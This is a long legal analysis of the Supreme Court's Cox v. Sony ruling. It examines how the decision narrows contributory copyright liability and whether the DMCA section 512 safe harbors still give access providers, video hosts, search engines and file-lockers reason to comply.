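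He also overstates what the statute requires of a company like Cox. He lists lack of knowledge, prompt removal and a system for receiving notices among the conditions of the safe harbor, but those conditions apply to hosting and linking services. He is right, though, that the *Cox* standard is easier to satisfy than the safe harbor. An ordinary internet company can refrain from advertising piracy without effort or loss, whereas carrying out a repeat-infringer policy takes staff time and loses the company customers.

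The safe harbor does seem to protect access providers from some contributory claims that *Cox* does not, because its conditions for them do not mention intent. Suppose a small provider advertises its fastest plan as the best way to get free films. That is inducement, so *Cox* does not protect the provider. But section 512(a) might still bar damages if the provider terminates repeat infringers and meets the other conditions. Such cases would be rare, since a company that wants pirates as customers is unlikely to disconnect them.

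### The charge of "SCOTUS nullification"

Corwin calls the decision a rare case of "SCOTUS nullification," by analogy with jury nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant they think broke the law. The Supreme Court can strike down a statute for violating the Constitution, but here, he argues, it disabled a statute because it disliked the consequences: enormous damages and the loss of internet access for many people who had not infringed.

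The comparison does not fit what the Court did. Jurors who nullify refuse to apply a rule to someone it covers, but the Court did not refuse the safe harbor to any provider that qualified for it. A provider that meets the conditions today has the same protection from damages as before. The Court changed the judge-made liability that the protection guards against. Corwin comes closer when he adds that the Court may instead have exploited a loophole Congress left.

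Corwin's account of the Court's motives is also hard to confirm. He believes that the "certainty of massive statutory damages" strongly influenced the outcome. Stewart and Justice Alito did raise the danger to internet access at the hearing, but Justice Thomas's stated reason was that holding Cox liable would go beyond the Court's precedents. Massive damages were also not certain, because the Fourth Circuit had ordered a new trial on damages, at which a jury could have awarded as little as about $7.5 million. Corwin writes incorrectly that the Fourth Circuit left the billion-dollar judgment in place.

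His point about the size of these awards is stronger. He notes that a song costs no more than 99 cents to download, so the jury's award of $99,830.29 per work equaled the price of about 100,000 downloads. He thinks any new law should deal with statutory damages first.

But he puts the chances that the current Congress will respond at "slim to none," citing partisan gridlock in an election year. Congress has since shown more interest than that suggests. Donaldson (2026), in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee on May 12 that *Cox* had left "a bit of a hole in the law." Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute, or legislate directly on infringement through online providers. Perlmutter also mentioned no-fault injunctions, which order a provider to act,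 for example by blocking a site, without a finding that it did wrong.

Later in the year, members of Congress introduced two site-blocking bills within ten days of each other, according to Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. One would shield providers from damages, a protection Corwin had expected them to demand. The bills may not pass, so his forecast may yet prove right. Both bills also concern blocking foreign pirate sites, so neither would be likely to restore the old pressure to terminate subscribers.

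### Three meanings of "no practical effect"

Corwin's conclusion could mean three different things:

- The safe harbor never decides a lawsuit. No provider uses it to win a case that it would otherwise lose.
- The safe harbor gives no reason to comply. A provider that meets the conditions is no safer than one that ignores them.
- The safe harbor changes no behavior. Providers treat notices and infringing customers just as they would if Congress had never passed section 512.

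Whether the safe harbor decides lawsuits, whether it gives providers a reason to comply, and whether providers do comply are separate questions. If copyright owners rarely sue providers that qualify, the safe harbor will decide few lawsuits but still give providers a strong reason to comply. A company that built an automated notice system years ago may keep running it after the legal reason for it is gone.

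Corwin relies on the Court's holding, the concession by Cox's lawyer at the hearing and Justice Sotomayor's complaint that the ruling made the safe harbor obsolete. This evidence about incentives supports the claim that an access provider now has little reason to comply, at least for contributory liability. It also makes it likely that the safe harbor will seldom decide a lawsuit against an access provider, since copyright owners have less reason to sue one.

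None of it is evidence about behavior. On that subject Corwin makes a forecast, and it sits badly with his conclusion. He expects notices and takedowns to continue in the billions, because lawyers will advise their clients to keep up the appearance of good corporate citizenship and because software now does most of the work. According to the longer article on CircleID, Google alone processed more than 3.5 billion takedown notices in 2025 and removed about 10 million items a day. (Since 3.5 billion a year is 9.6 million a day, the daily figure seems to assume that Google acted on nearly every notice.)

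Section 512 sets the form of a takedown notice and the procedure for contesting one, so it is hard to believe that it contributed nothing to billions of removals, even though providers might have handled complaints somehow without it. If the removals continue, the safe harbor will still have an effect, even if only through habit and existing software. Google's figures are also weak evidence about Cox, because the safe harbor for access providers does not require notice and takedown.

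### Lawsuits against access providers

Corwin's claim is strongest for access providers. Before *Cox*, record labels and film studios sued several of them for failing to disconnect repeat infringers. The ruling all but ended these suits. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* reports that the labels dropped both cases less than a month after the ruling, although billions of dollars were at stake. Film companies dropped a similar suit against the provider RCN and cannot refile it. A case against another provider, WideOpenWest, ended a month after that.

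The labels' own suit against RCN is the exception. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that RCN calls it the last of its kind. A case against RCN's sister company Grande is still formally open, but only because Grande wants a ruling in its favor. These providers did not have to prove that they had qualified for the safe harbor, because *Cox* had removed the main claim against them and the copyright owners mostly dropped their suits voluntarily.

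RCN's case also shows that the *Cox* rule can be much cheaper to use. The labels sued in 2019. In May 2022 a magistrate judge postponed all questioning of witnesses until the two sides resolved their dispute over documents, which included RCN's internal DMCA records. The parties have since sent the court at least 20 letters about the dispute, and the questioning has still not begun. RCN now argues that the judge should dismiss the complaint because Cox's case was virtually identical. A provider that wins on this ground does not have to show how it treated repeat infringers, whereas one that relies on the safe harbor must prove that it reasonably implemented its policy on them. Corwin does not mention this advantage, but it strengthens his argument.

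The labels also accuse RCN of vicarious infringement. National Law Review's *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (2026) describes that theory as still open because the Supreme Court did not address it in *Cox*. RCN answers that it does not profit directly from piracy, since its subscribers pay the same price whether they pirate music or browse social media. The Fourth Circuit accepted that reasoning in Cox's case, but its decision does not bind the New Jersey federal court hearing RCN's case. An access provider outside the Fourth Circuit may therefore still have some use for the safe harbor.

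### Reasons left to comply

Lawyers disagree about how much incentive providers still have to comply with the DMCA. Mass Law Blog suggests that every online provider may now ask why it should bother complying at all. The National Law Review article more cautiously calls the safe harbor "less important" and says that internet providers may reconsider the cost of their enforcement programs. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the DMCA for an additional layer of protection. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Perkins Coie is largely concerned with platforms where other people post material.

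Suzanne Hengl of the law firm Baker Botts thinks the ruling is not a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for providers that ignore takedown notices. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, she notes that Justice Thomas described Cox's enforcement in detail, which she takes as a sign that a provider's response to notices still matters to the Court. This infers a lot from a description of the facts, since ignoring a notice does not induce anyone to infringe. But a record of warnings can help a provider rebut a claim that it encouraged infringement, as it helped Cox. That gives providers a reason to send warnings, which are inexpensive, and a much weaker reason to terminate accounts. This incentive comes from the *Cox* test and would exist without the safe harbor.

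Section 512 may itself give some access providers a reason to keep applying a repeat-infringer policy to their internet subscribers. To qualify for a safe harbor, a provider needs a policy that provides for terminating repeat infringers among the "subscribers and account holders of the service provider's system or network," according to the statute as quoted by Nova Southeastern University. A cable company that also stores its customers' files needs such a policy for the hosting safe harbor. If it stopped applying the policy to its internet subscribers, a copyright owner could argue that it no longer met this requirement, even for stored files. The company would reply that section 512(n) treats its activities separately. It might well win, but a cautious lawyer could still advise it to keep one policy for everyone.

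The copyright office at Nova Southeastern nonetheless agrees with Corwin. It writes that the Court has turned the safe harbor provisions into "mere surplusage" and asks why anyone would need defenses if there is no liability to begin with. That is nearly true for contributory claims against access providers. But the office extends the conclusion to the safe harbor provisions in general without discussing companies that host or link to material. It also presents the ruling as contrary to the DMCA's clear language on repeat infringers. That language sets a condition for protection, so it is consistent with a ruling that a provider without protection owes nothing.

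Cotropia and Gibson take the opposite view under the heading "The DMCA Is Not a Dead Letter." They argue that people who complain about the ruling's effect on the DMCA misunderstand the statute's purpose. In their view, Congress left the liability rules to the courts, and *Cox* has now given the ordinary defenses "definite content."

This is a good answer to the charge that the Court defied Congress, but it does not show that complying still benefits an access provider. A temporary protection may have served its purpose and still be of no use once a permanent one replaces it. Cotropia and Gibson say that a company that only transmits data cannot be contributorily liable unless it induces infringement. They suspect that essentially the same rule will apply to search engines, and they consider the position of hosting platforms uncertain. They therefore agree with Corwin on much of how the ruling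 changes incentives, and disagree mainly about whether that result is faithful to the statute.

### Notices, warnings and terminations since the ruling

There is very little public evidence about what access providers have done since March 2026. No large provider appears to have published how many notices it has received, warnings it has sent or accounts it has terminated. It is also unclear whether Cox still uses its strike system.

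Before the ruling, Cox Communications' *Digital Millenium Copyright Act and Online Copyright Infringement* explained that Cox emailed subscribers the complaints against them, with the title of the work and the date and time. Comcast told its customers that it had a repeat-infringer policy for accounts that received multiple notices.

Mediacom's *Copyright and Trademark Policy* (2019), last updated on September 23, 2019, was still on the cable company's website after the ruling and still told copyright owners that they could send notices under the DMCA. This is a small piece of evidence, since it shows only that Mediacom had not rewritten the page. Leaving an old policy online takes no effort, and a company's practice can depart far from its written policy, as Cox's did.

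Providers were secretive about this subject long before *Cox*. When the news site TorrentFreak asked major American providers in 2019 how they dealt with repeat infringers, none acknowledged its first email. TorrentFreak's *Major US ISPs Refuse to Discuss Repeat Infringer Policies* (2019) had to quote the companies' websites instead. Much of what outsiders know about Cox's conduct, including the 32 terminations and the internal emails about revenue, came out because copyright owners sued. Now that they have dropped nearly all such suits, such evidence will probably become even scarcer.

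Josh Bercu of USTelecom, a trade group whose members include internet providers that benefit from the ruling, says little has changed. In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, his June 2026 IPWatchdog response to Perlmutter's testimony, he writes that internet providers still want to work with copyright owners and that the incentives that have historically driven cooperation "are unchanged." He adds that this is not conjecture, but he gives no figures and names no provider that has kept its program.

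Bercu's statement about incentives cannot be right if taken literally, because the risk of contributory liability was one of the incentives, and Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that a victory would remove that risk. But Bercu also complains that before *Cox*, copyright owners sued providers even though they were cooperating. If complying gave providers so little security, the safe harbor was already a weaker incentive than its defenders suggest, and the ruling removed less than they fear. Other motives he may have in mind, such as good relations with film studios, could have survived the ruling.

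People on the copyright owners' side describe the old incentives differently. In a statement reproduced in C4SIF's *Cox Communications v. Sony* (2026), Karyn Temple of the Motion Picture Association called contributory infringement a key factor in fostering cooperation between copyright owners and online providers. Clement had told the justices that the safe harbor gave providers a reason to negotiate. ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* reports that Perlmutter also suggested the ruling had changed providers' incentives. ARL, an association of research libraries, supported Cox.

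These statements all concern what providers have reason to do, not what they have done. Comparing the number of warnings and terminations per thousand notices before and after March 2026 would do much to settle the question, but the providers hold those records. For now, the claim that the safe harbor changes no behavior is unproven even for access providers, and so is Bercu's assurance that cooperation continues as before.

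### Whether contributory liability is all the safe harbor blocks

Corwin's claim covers the whole safe harbor, including the parts for hosting and linking. His argument therefore requires a stronger premise than the one he opens with: that the safe harbor protects providers against contributory liability and nothing else. If it also protects them against other claims, a provider that fully satisfies *Cox* can still benefit from the statute.

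He comes close to saying this in the longer article on CircleID, where he describes the safe harbor as a defense to allegations of "contributory copyright liability." But a few paragraphs earlier, he calls it a defense against copyright infringement liability in general. He also mentions that Sony sued Cox for vicarious infringement but does not ask what would protect a provider against that claim if it gave up the safe harbor.

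The broader description is accurate because section 512 covers direct, contributory, and vicarious infringement, while the *Cox* test applies only to contributory infringement. A provider that has never encouraged anyone to infringe can still be directly or vicariously liable.

The mistake matters little for access providers like Cox, so Corwin's conclusion is nearly right for them. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim against Cox, and even the government's lawyer saw no plausible direct claim against it. A video site has more reason to worry about direct and vicarious claims, because it stores infringing copies on its own servers, shows them to the public and may sell advertising next to them.

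## Claims that the safe harbors still block

Ochoa expects hosting providers to keep following notice and takedown, because section 512(c) would protect them from the direct and vicarious claims that *Cox* left untouched. This reasoning holds only if such claims can succeed against hosts and section 512(c) would defeat them, and neither is obviously true. Courts often refuse to treat a company as a direct infringer merely because its computers copied something automatically. Section 512(c) also excludes providers that control infringement and profit from it, and vicarious infringers are defined in nearly the same way.

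### Copies on a host's own servers

Hosting a video involves copying it. As Judge Cabranes (2012) described in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, YouTube's software made at least one exact copy of each uploaded clip and at least one more in Flash, a format that most users could play, then streamed the clip to anyone who asked for it. Viacom, the English Premier League and other copyright owners sued YouTube in 2007 over the copying, display and public performance of about 79,000 clips, alleging both direct and secondary infringement.

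The Ninth Circuit applies the "server" test to some of these claims. Under this test, a website displays a photograph if it stores the photograph on its own servers and sends it to the user, but not if it only tells the user's browser where to find a copy on someone else's. In the 2007 image-search case against Amazon and Google, other companies stored the full-size photographs, so Google did not display them. Google did store the thumbnails, so it needed fair use to excuse displaying them. A video host stores the whole work, so this test counts against it.

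But courts also require volitional conduct, which means that the defendant must have done something to cause the particular copy, beyond running a system that copies whatever its users tell it to. The defendant need not have meant to break the law. Judge Whyte applied this rule to Netcom in 1995, and the Fourth Circuit later applied it to LoopNet. The usual comparison is a self-service copy shop. If a customer uses the shop's machine to copy a novel, the customer makes the copy, not the shop. If a clerk makes the copy, the shop is a direct infringer, even if the clerk wrongly believes that the novel is out of copyright.

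On this reasoning, the person who uploads a film is the direct infringer and the host usually is not. That gives hosts a good answer to most direct claims without section 512, but it may fail. The Fourth Circuit divided two to one over LoopNet, whose employee had looked at each photograph before it went online. A video host also does things that no user asked for. YouTube, for example, chooses to convert clips, recommend them next to other clips and, in some cases, supply them to other companies. A copyright owner can argue that YouTube itself causes those copies and performances.

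Section 512(c) lets a host avoid most of this argument. It covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user," and the copyright owners said YouTube did much more than store videos. Cabranes held that the safe harbor still covers converting videos, playing them and recommending related ones. He sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether it also covers supplying clips to other companies. Perkins Coie lists direct infringement first among its reasons for providers to keep complying.

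The safe harbor gives a company little protection, though, when there is strong evidence that the company itself infringed. If an employee chooses a film and uploads it, the company has plainly made the copy, and it will struggle to show that a user directed the storage. The trial court ruled for Vimeo on the 281 videos that users had uploaded, but left 26 others in dispute because Vimeo's employees had uploaded them. In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung*, Judge Berzon (2013) drew a similar line for Gary Fung, who ran websites for finding pirated films. She said that files users had uploaded to his sites could fall under section 512(c) if he met its other conditions, but she did not say the same of files his software had gathered from elsewhere.

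So for direct infringement, section 512(c) mainly protects the automatic processing of users' uploads, which the volition requirement probably protects anyway. That protection is useful, but it would be a weak reason to maintain a large takedown department. Ochoa's argument depends more on vicarious infringement.

### A flat fee is not a direct benefit

According to Ochoa, most courts find that a defendant can supervise infringement if it can terminate the user's access. Access providers and hosts can nearly always do that, so many vicarious claims depend on whether the defendant had a direct financial interest.

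Courts still rely on a contrast from the 1963 case about bootleg records in H. L. Green's stores. A landlord who charges a fixed rent gains nothing when a tenant infringes, but a dance hall gains when the band plays unlicensed hits because the music brings in customers. The benefit need not be a share of the infringing sales. In a 1996 case, vendors at a swap meet sold pirated records. The operator took no commission, but it collected money for admission, parking and snacks from people who came to buy the records. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because the records were a "draw" for customers.

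The Fourth Circuit compared two internet cases when it considered the claim against Cox in 2024. Napster had a direct interest in infringement because more pirated music attracted more users, and its future revenue depended on them. AOL had no such interest in the infringing material that someone had posted on a forum its subscribers could access. Nobody had shown that customers joined AOL for that material or left when it disappeared.

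Sony tried to show that Cox was more like Napster. Peer-to-peer file-sharing made up about 13 percent of the traffic on Cox's network, and over 99 percent of that file-sharing was infringing. Cox charged more for faster connections and advertised its speeds by how quickly a subscriber could download songs. Residential subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid more per month, on average, than those with one or two.

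The judges found that none of this proved a direct financial benefit. People also buy fast connections for lawful streaming, video games or large families, and Sony's expert did not claim to know why any customer had paid for one. There was also no evidence that anyone had chosen Cox over a competitor because it was lenient. The email about the customer who paid $317.63 a month showed that Cox wanted to keep his subscription, but he would have paid the same if he had stopped infringing. The court therefore reversed the vicarious liability verdict without deciding whether Cox could supervise its subscribers.

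The court reasoned that Cox would have earned the same if all its subscribers had stopped infringing, while Sony focused on the income Cox would have lost by disconnecting them. Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024) objects that profiting from the operation in which the infringement occurs should be enough for liability. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025) answers that a landlord who will not evict an infringing tenant is avoiding a loss, not profiting from the infringement.

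The government's argument is stronger, because under Sony's rule almost any business that kept a paying customer would benefit directly from whatever the customer did. But the ruling for Cox also depended on gaps in the evidence. A copyright owner might have a stronger case against another provider if a credible survey showed that many subscribers would cancel or choose a cheaper plan if they could not pirate films.

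The Supreme Court's docket for Sony's petition, *Sony Music Entertainment, et al., Petitioners v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al* (2024), shows that the justices asked for the government's views in November 2024 and refused to hear the case on June 30, 2025, without giving reasons. The government had advised them to refuse, arguing that the ruling was correct and that the appeals courts did not disagree about the rule. It also thought the facts were unusual, since vicarious liability typically concerns a company's employees or agents. A dance hall might be liable for the band it hires, but not necessarily for customers who record the band on their phones.

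A video host that sells advertising is in a weaker position than Cox. If a pirated film gets a million views, the host can show ads a million times, and it may lose many of those views when the film is gone. Ochoa thinks some lower courts will hold that advertising-supported services benefit directly from infringement. The law professor Justin Hughes told Bloomberg Government that vicarious liability is "still a sticky wicket" for sites that host other people's work. The copyright owner would still have to show that pirated material draws viewers, not merely that some came across it while looking for something else.

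Not every host faces this risk. A backup service that charges $10 a month for private storage, shows no advertisements and does not let strangers search customers' files looks much more like a landlord. Its direct liability is doubtful too, because its customers choose what to copy. Ochoa's reasons for following notice and takedown are considerably weaker for such a company than for YouTube.

### The exclusion for control and profit

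Even when a vicarious claim is strong, section 512(c) may not help the host much, because it excludes hosts that profit directly from infringement they have the "right and ability to control." If that phrase has the same meaning as in vicarious liability, every host that needs protection from a vicarious claim is ineligible for it, and half of Ochoa's argument fails.

The copyright owners suing YouTube read the statute that way. They cited a House committee report on an early version of the bill, which said that the words about control codified an element of vicarious liability. YouTube argued instead that a host cannot control an infringement until it knows about the specific item. The trial judge adopted YouTube's reading, as did the Ninth Circuit in a 2011 opinion about the video site Veoh.

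Cabranes rejected both readings. On YouTube's reading, the exclusion would add nothing, because a host that knows about a specific infringing clip and leaves it up already fails the knowledge condition. On the copyright owners' reading, a host that profited from infringement would lose the safe harbor for being able to remove material, even though the safe harbor requires hosts to be able to do so.

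He therefore required "something more" than the power to remove material. He did not fully define that phrase, but he gave two examples of a provider exerting "substantial influence" over its users. One was a company that gave its member websites detailed instructions on layout and content, and refused access to those that did not comply. The other was inducement of the kind in *Grokster*.

The Ninth Circuit then replaced its opinion about Veoh with the 2013 version of *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners*, which followed the Second Circuit and again let Veoh keep its safe harbor. UMG, a record company, had argued that Veoh profited from infringement it could control. According to Berzon, Veoh's general ability to find infringing videos and cut off access to them was not enough to show control, and there was no evidence that Veoh had induced infringement or otherwise exerted substantial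 influence over its users.

Reese (2011) observes that many of the safe harbor's conditions parallel the elements of liability without being identical to them. In the Ninth Circuit, "direct financial benefit" means much the same for the safe harbor as for vicarious liability, and only the meaning of control differs. A host might earn advertising money from pirated videos and be able to remove them, but not otherwise steer what people upload. It could be vicariously liable, because the ability to remove videos is enough control for that, but still qualify for the safe harbor, because exclusion requires more control. Because of this difference, section 512(c) protects hosts from vicarious claims.

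The Second Circuit kept this protection broad when it ruled for Vimeo in 2025. Vimeo earned some of its money from advertising, banned several kinds of video and promoted others on a "Staff Picks" channel. EMI argued that these editorial judgments gave Vimeo substantial influence. The court disagreed, partly because of the volume of videos. In 2012 users posted about 43,000 new videos a day, or more than 15 million a year. Vimeo had 74 employees, so each would have had to watch more than 200,000 videos that year to review them all.

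The Second Circuit contrasted Vimeo with LiveJournal, which reviewed every submission before publication and rejected nearly two thirds. In LiveJournal's case, the Ninth Circuit had told a trial court to consider whether this amounted to control. The Second Circuit reasoned that Congress wanted to spare hosts the huge cost of checking every post for infringement, and that a host already examining every post for its own purposes could check for infringement at little extra cost. A host may therefore weaken its safe harbor by supervising its users more closely. A site that moderates carefully and wants to keep its protection from damages has to stop somewhere short of choosing what its users may say, but no court has said exactly where it must stop.

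Ochoa's argument therefore still holds despite the exclusion, at least for large platforms that leave most choices to their users. It also explains why notices still matter to hosts after *Cox*. If courts apply *Cox* as written, ignoring a notice does not by itself make a host contributorily liable. But a host that ignores one can lose the defense that would have stopped a vicarious or direct claim over the same video.

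### Whether an inducer can qualify

*Cox* does not protect a host that encourages infringement. The film studios that sued Fung argued that section 512 should not either, because inducement is inherently incompatible with the safe harbors. The trial judge agreed, but Judge Berzon rejected the argument on appeal. She wrote that Congress had not excluded any type of copyright liability from section 512, and that a company might encourage infringement while still removing the repeat infringers it could identify. Courts should therefore decide separately whether a provider induced infringement and whether it qualifies for a safe harbor.

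Fung failed on both counts. His main site, isoHunt, collected torrent files, which contain no films but let a user's software find the pieces of a film on other people's computers. The site listed the 20 highest-grossing films then in American theaters and invited users to upload a torrent for each. Fung personally helped people find pirated films, get them to play and burn them onto DVDs. These acts made him liable for inducement.

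The same conduct disqualified Fung from the safe harbors for hosting and linking. He had red-flag knowledge because the films were so recent and well known that any reasonable person would have seen that strangers had no license to share them. He had control because he exerted substantial influence by urging users to share them. He also profited directly from the infringement. He had promoted his sites to an advertiser by pointing to the television shows and films that visitors searched for most, and the great majority of the material available through the sites was infringing.

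An inducer would have to be unusual to keep the hosting safe harbor. A possible example is an activist who runs a free video site with no advertisements, tells the public that copyright is unjust and invites people to share whatever they like. She removes each video when she receives a notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. Her invitation may well be inducement, and it may give her control over the infringement, but she gets no financial benefit from it and doesn't know of specific infringing videos before the notices arrive. She might qualify under Berzon's approach, though a commercial pirate site almost certainly would not.

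Companies less brazen than isoHunt can also risk losing the safe harbor. Vimeo encouraged users to make "lip-dubs," videos in which people mouth the words of a song, and its own employees made one that drew millions of views. The Second Circuit saw force in the argument that this should disqualify Vimeo from the safe harbor, since users would probably choose popular copyrighted songs. EMI had waived the point, so the court did not decide it. A host that encourages similar videos today risks both an inducement claim, which *Cox* allows, and the loss of its best defense to that claim.

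The rule is different for access providers, because section 512(a) has no conditions about knowledge, control or profit. Fung also claimed this safe harbor for his trackers, the computers that coordinated downloads. He lost because section 512(a) covers connections between points that users specify, and his trackers selected which users' computers to connect. That reason would not apply to an ordinary access provider, even one that had advertised its service to pirates.

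### Four providers, each facing claims over 1,000 works

To see what this means in money, suppose copyright owners sue four companies, each over 1,000 works that its users infringed. The access provider charges a flat monthly fee. The video host shows advertisements beside users' uploads. The search engine links to pirated copies on other sites. The file-locker, a site where people store files and share links to them, advertises itself as the easiest place to get new films. All four carry out a repeat-infringer policy, and the last three remove material or links promptly after a valid notice.

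Congress set statutory damages per work, not per copy or per legal theory. A host that is both directly and vicariously liable for a film pays one award for it, however many people watched it. For 1,000 works, the ordinary range is therefore $750,000 to $30 million, and the maximum for willful infringement is $150 million. *Cox* reduced the number of ways to win such an award, but the full range is still available if only a vicarious claim succeeds.

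| Provider | Contributory claim after *Cox* | Direct claim | Vicarious claim | Would a safe harbor stop what survives? | Statutory damages at stake without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access provider, flat fee | Fails | Very weak | Fails in the Fourth Circuit, weak elsewhere | Yes, 512(a) | Probably none; $750,000 to $30 million if a vicarious claim succeeds |
| Video host with advertising | Fails, if courts apply *Cox* as written | Possible, but volition is a good defense | Strong if pirated videos draw viewers | Yes, 512(c), unless the host has substantial influence over users | $750,000 to $30 million; up to $150 million if willful |
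| Search engine | Fails, if courts apply *Cox* as written | Weak for links, stronger for stored thumbnails | Weak, since it cannot control other sites | Yes for links, 512(d); less clear for thumbnails | Probably little; the same range for any works it is liable for |
| File-locker marketed to pirates | Survives as inducement | Possible | Strong | Probably not | $750,000 to $150 million |

Before *Cox*, the Ninth Circuit could hold a search engine liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it. The Department of Justice argued in *Cox* that no appeals court, including the Ninth Circuit, had adopted the right standard, and the "simple measures" test is hard to reconcile with the standard the Supreme Court then announced. The vicarious liability claim was already weak because Google can remove a link but cannot stop another website from infringing.

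The video host's liability depends heavily on why it loses the safe harbor. Suppose it ignores notices about 10 of the 1,000 works and removes the rest. Berzon noted that the law is unclear on whether a host that knows of specific infringements loses protection only for those or more broadly. On the narrow view, the host can owe damages on 10 works, or $7,500 to $300,000 at the ordinary rates. On the broad view, it can owe damages on all 1,000. But she held that a host that fails the control and profit condition loses protection for every infringement on the service. A finding of substantial influence could therefore cost the host 100 times as much as ignoring the notices about 10 works would on the narrow view.

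The host's state of mind also affects the amount. If it had no reason to know that its acts were infringing, a court could reduce the award to $200 per work, or $200,000 in all. The Department of Justice argued that a company should count as willful only if it knows that its own conduct is unlawful or recklessly disregards that possibility, and that knowing its users are infringing is not enough. Under that standard, a host that reasonably believed it could leave the videos up would face a maximum of $30 million instead of $150 million. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this argument.

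Section 512(c) is unlikely to protect the file-locker, even though it removes files after every notice. Its advertising is evidence of inducement, and under the reasoning in Fung's case, that evidence also suggests control. If pirated films bring in its paying customers, it also profits directly from the infringement. To qualify for the safe harbor, it would have to show that the films did not bring in those customers, or that its slogan had little influence on what people uploaded.

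The access provider faces less risk than the video host, but complying costs it more. A host can usually comply by deleting a file that nobody was paying for, while an access provider has to give up a customer. Suppose the host has a 15 percent chance of losing on a direct or vicarious claim, the access provider has a 1 percent chance, and a court would award $5,000 for each of 1,000 works. The host's expected damages are $750,000, and the access provider's are $50,000. If the host spends $20 processing each notice, removing 1,000 videos costs it $20,000. If the access provider has to terminate 200 customers who each pay $80 a month, it loses $192,000 in revenue over a year. These probabilities and prices are invented, but the contrast is realistic.

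### The value of a second defense

The table assumes that courts will apply *Cox* as written to every kind of provider, but they may not. The lawyer Jeffrey Wakolbinger told Bloomberg Government that judges may find companies that host content "much less of a sympathetic actor." He would not rule out liability for a provider that deliberately ignored infringement. Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous. Until appeals courts settle the question, a host that relies on *Cox* alone risks liability if courts read the decision narrowly.

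Perkins Coie recommends complying with the safe harbors as a "belt-and-suspenders" approach. The firm calls compliance fairly simple and inexpensive, and says it makes a provider much more likely to end a lawsuit early, on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. The firm is too optimistic about ending lawsuits early, given that Vimeo's case took more than 15 years.

YouTube won summary judgment in 2010 because it had removed specific items when copyright owners reported them. Two years later Judge Cabranes set that judgment aside, partly because of emails the founders had exchanged in 2005. One founder wanted to take down some Bud Light commercials. Another asked to leave them up, since "another week or two can't hurt," and the third reported that he had put all 28 back. A jury could infer from these emails that YouTube knew about specific infringing clips, though it was unclear whether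 any of those clips were part of the lawsuit.

Under *Cox*, emails like these would matter much less to a contributory claim, because leaving a clip online is not the same as encouraging anyone to upload it. But a host could still lose its safe harbor because of them, and with it the protection from vicarious and direct claims. A host that wants both defenses therefore needs its employees to handle infringing clips more carefully than they might if contributory infringement were the only risk.

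How much the safe harbor adds to a *Cox* defense also depends on why that defense might fail. Suppose a host has an 80 percent chance of defeating a contributory claim under *Cox* and an 85 percent chance of qualifying for the safe harbor. If the two were independent, its chance of losing would be 3 percent (20 percent of 15 percent), compared with 20 percent under *Cox* alone. They are close to independent if the danger is that a court will limit *Cox* to access providers, because that ruling would not depend on the host's conduct. But if the danger is that the host's advertising encouraged piracy, that advertising may defeat both defenses, as Fung's messages to his users did. The safe harbor therefore helps most when a host has behaved well but fears an unfavorable reading of *Cox*.

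## How courts have applied Cox since March 2026

Six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a federal judge in California let a photographer pursue direct, contributory and vicarious claims against Twitter for ignoring his takedown notices. Later rulings have differed. Most came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and none of those below is an appeals court decision on how *Cox* applies to a hosting provider.

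| Ruling in 2026 | Defendant | Result | Role of section 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grecco v. Twitter*, March 31 | Host | Direct, contributory and vicarious claims go forward | Ignoring notices probably forfeits it |
| *UMG v. Grande*, April 6 | Access provider | Supreme Court vacates the record labels' win | None |
| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, May 5 | AI developer | Contributory claim goes forward | None |
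| *Art Records v. YouTube*, June 9 | Host | Refusing takedown requests is not volitional conduct | None on this point |
| NewsBreak appeal, August | News aggregator | Fifth Circuit declines to adopt the server test | None reported |
| *Quilici v. Tesla*, September 2 | User of a platform | Contributory claim goes forward | None |
| *DISH v. Virtual Systems*, November | Host | $41.85 million default judgment stands | Host did not appear in time to claim it |

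### Photographs that Twitter left online

Michael Grecco, a photographer, sued Twitter (now X) over 111 photographs that its users had posted. He alleged that Twitter did nothing after he sent takedown notices for them. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong ruled that he had sued too late over 38 of them but let him continue with the other 73. Statutory damages on 73 works run from $54,750 to $2.19 million, or up to $10.95 million if the infringement was willful.

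The judge applied the old test for contributory infringement and found that Twitter had known of the photographs and failed to take a simple measure against them. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Grecco's notices had identified specific works, Twitter had taken no action, and Grecco alleged that Twitter's infringement was willful. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) suspects that she had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. He objects that Cox also received many notices and took no action.

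Goldman overstates this, since Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) interprets the footnote as resting on that difference. But the difference does not justify Judge Frimpong's ruling, because the majority's test in *Cox* does not require warnings. She herself found that failing to remove the photographs did not show an aim to promote infringement. Twitter also clearly has lawful uses, so Grecco could not prove intent in either of the two possible ways.

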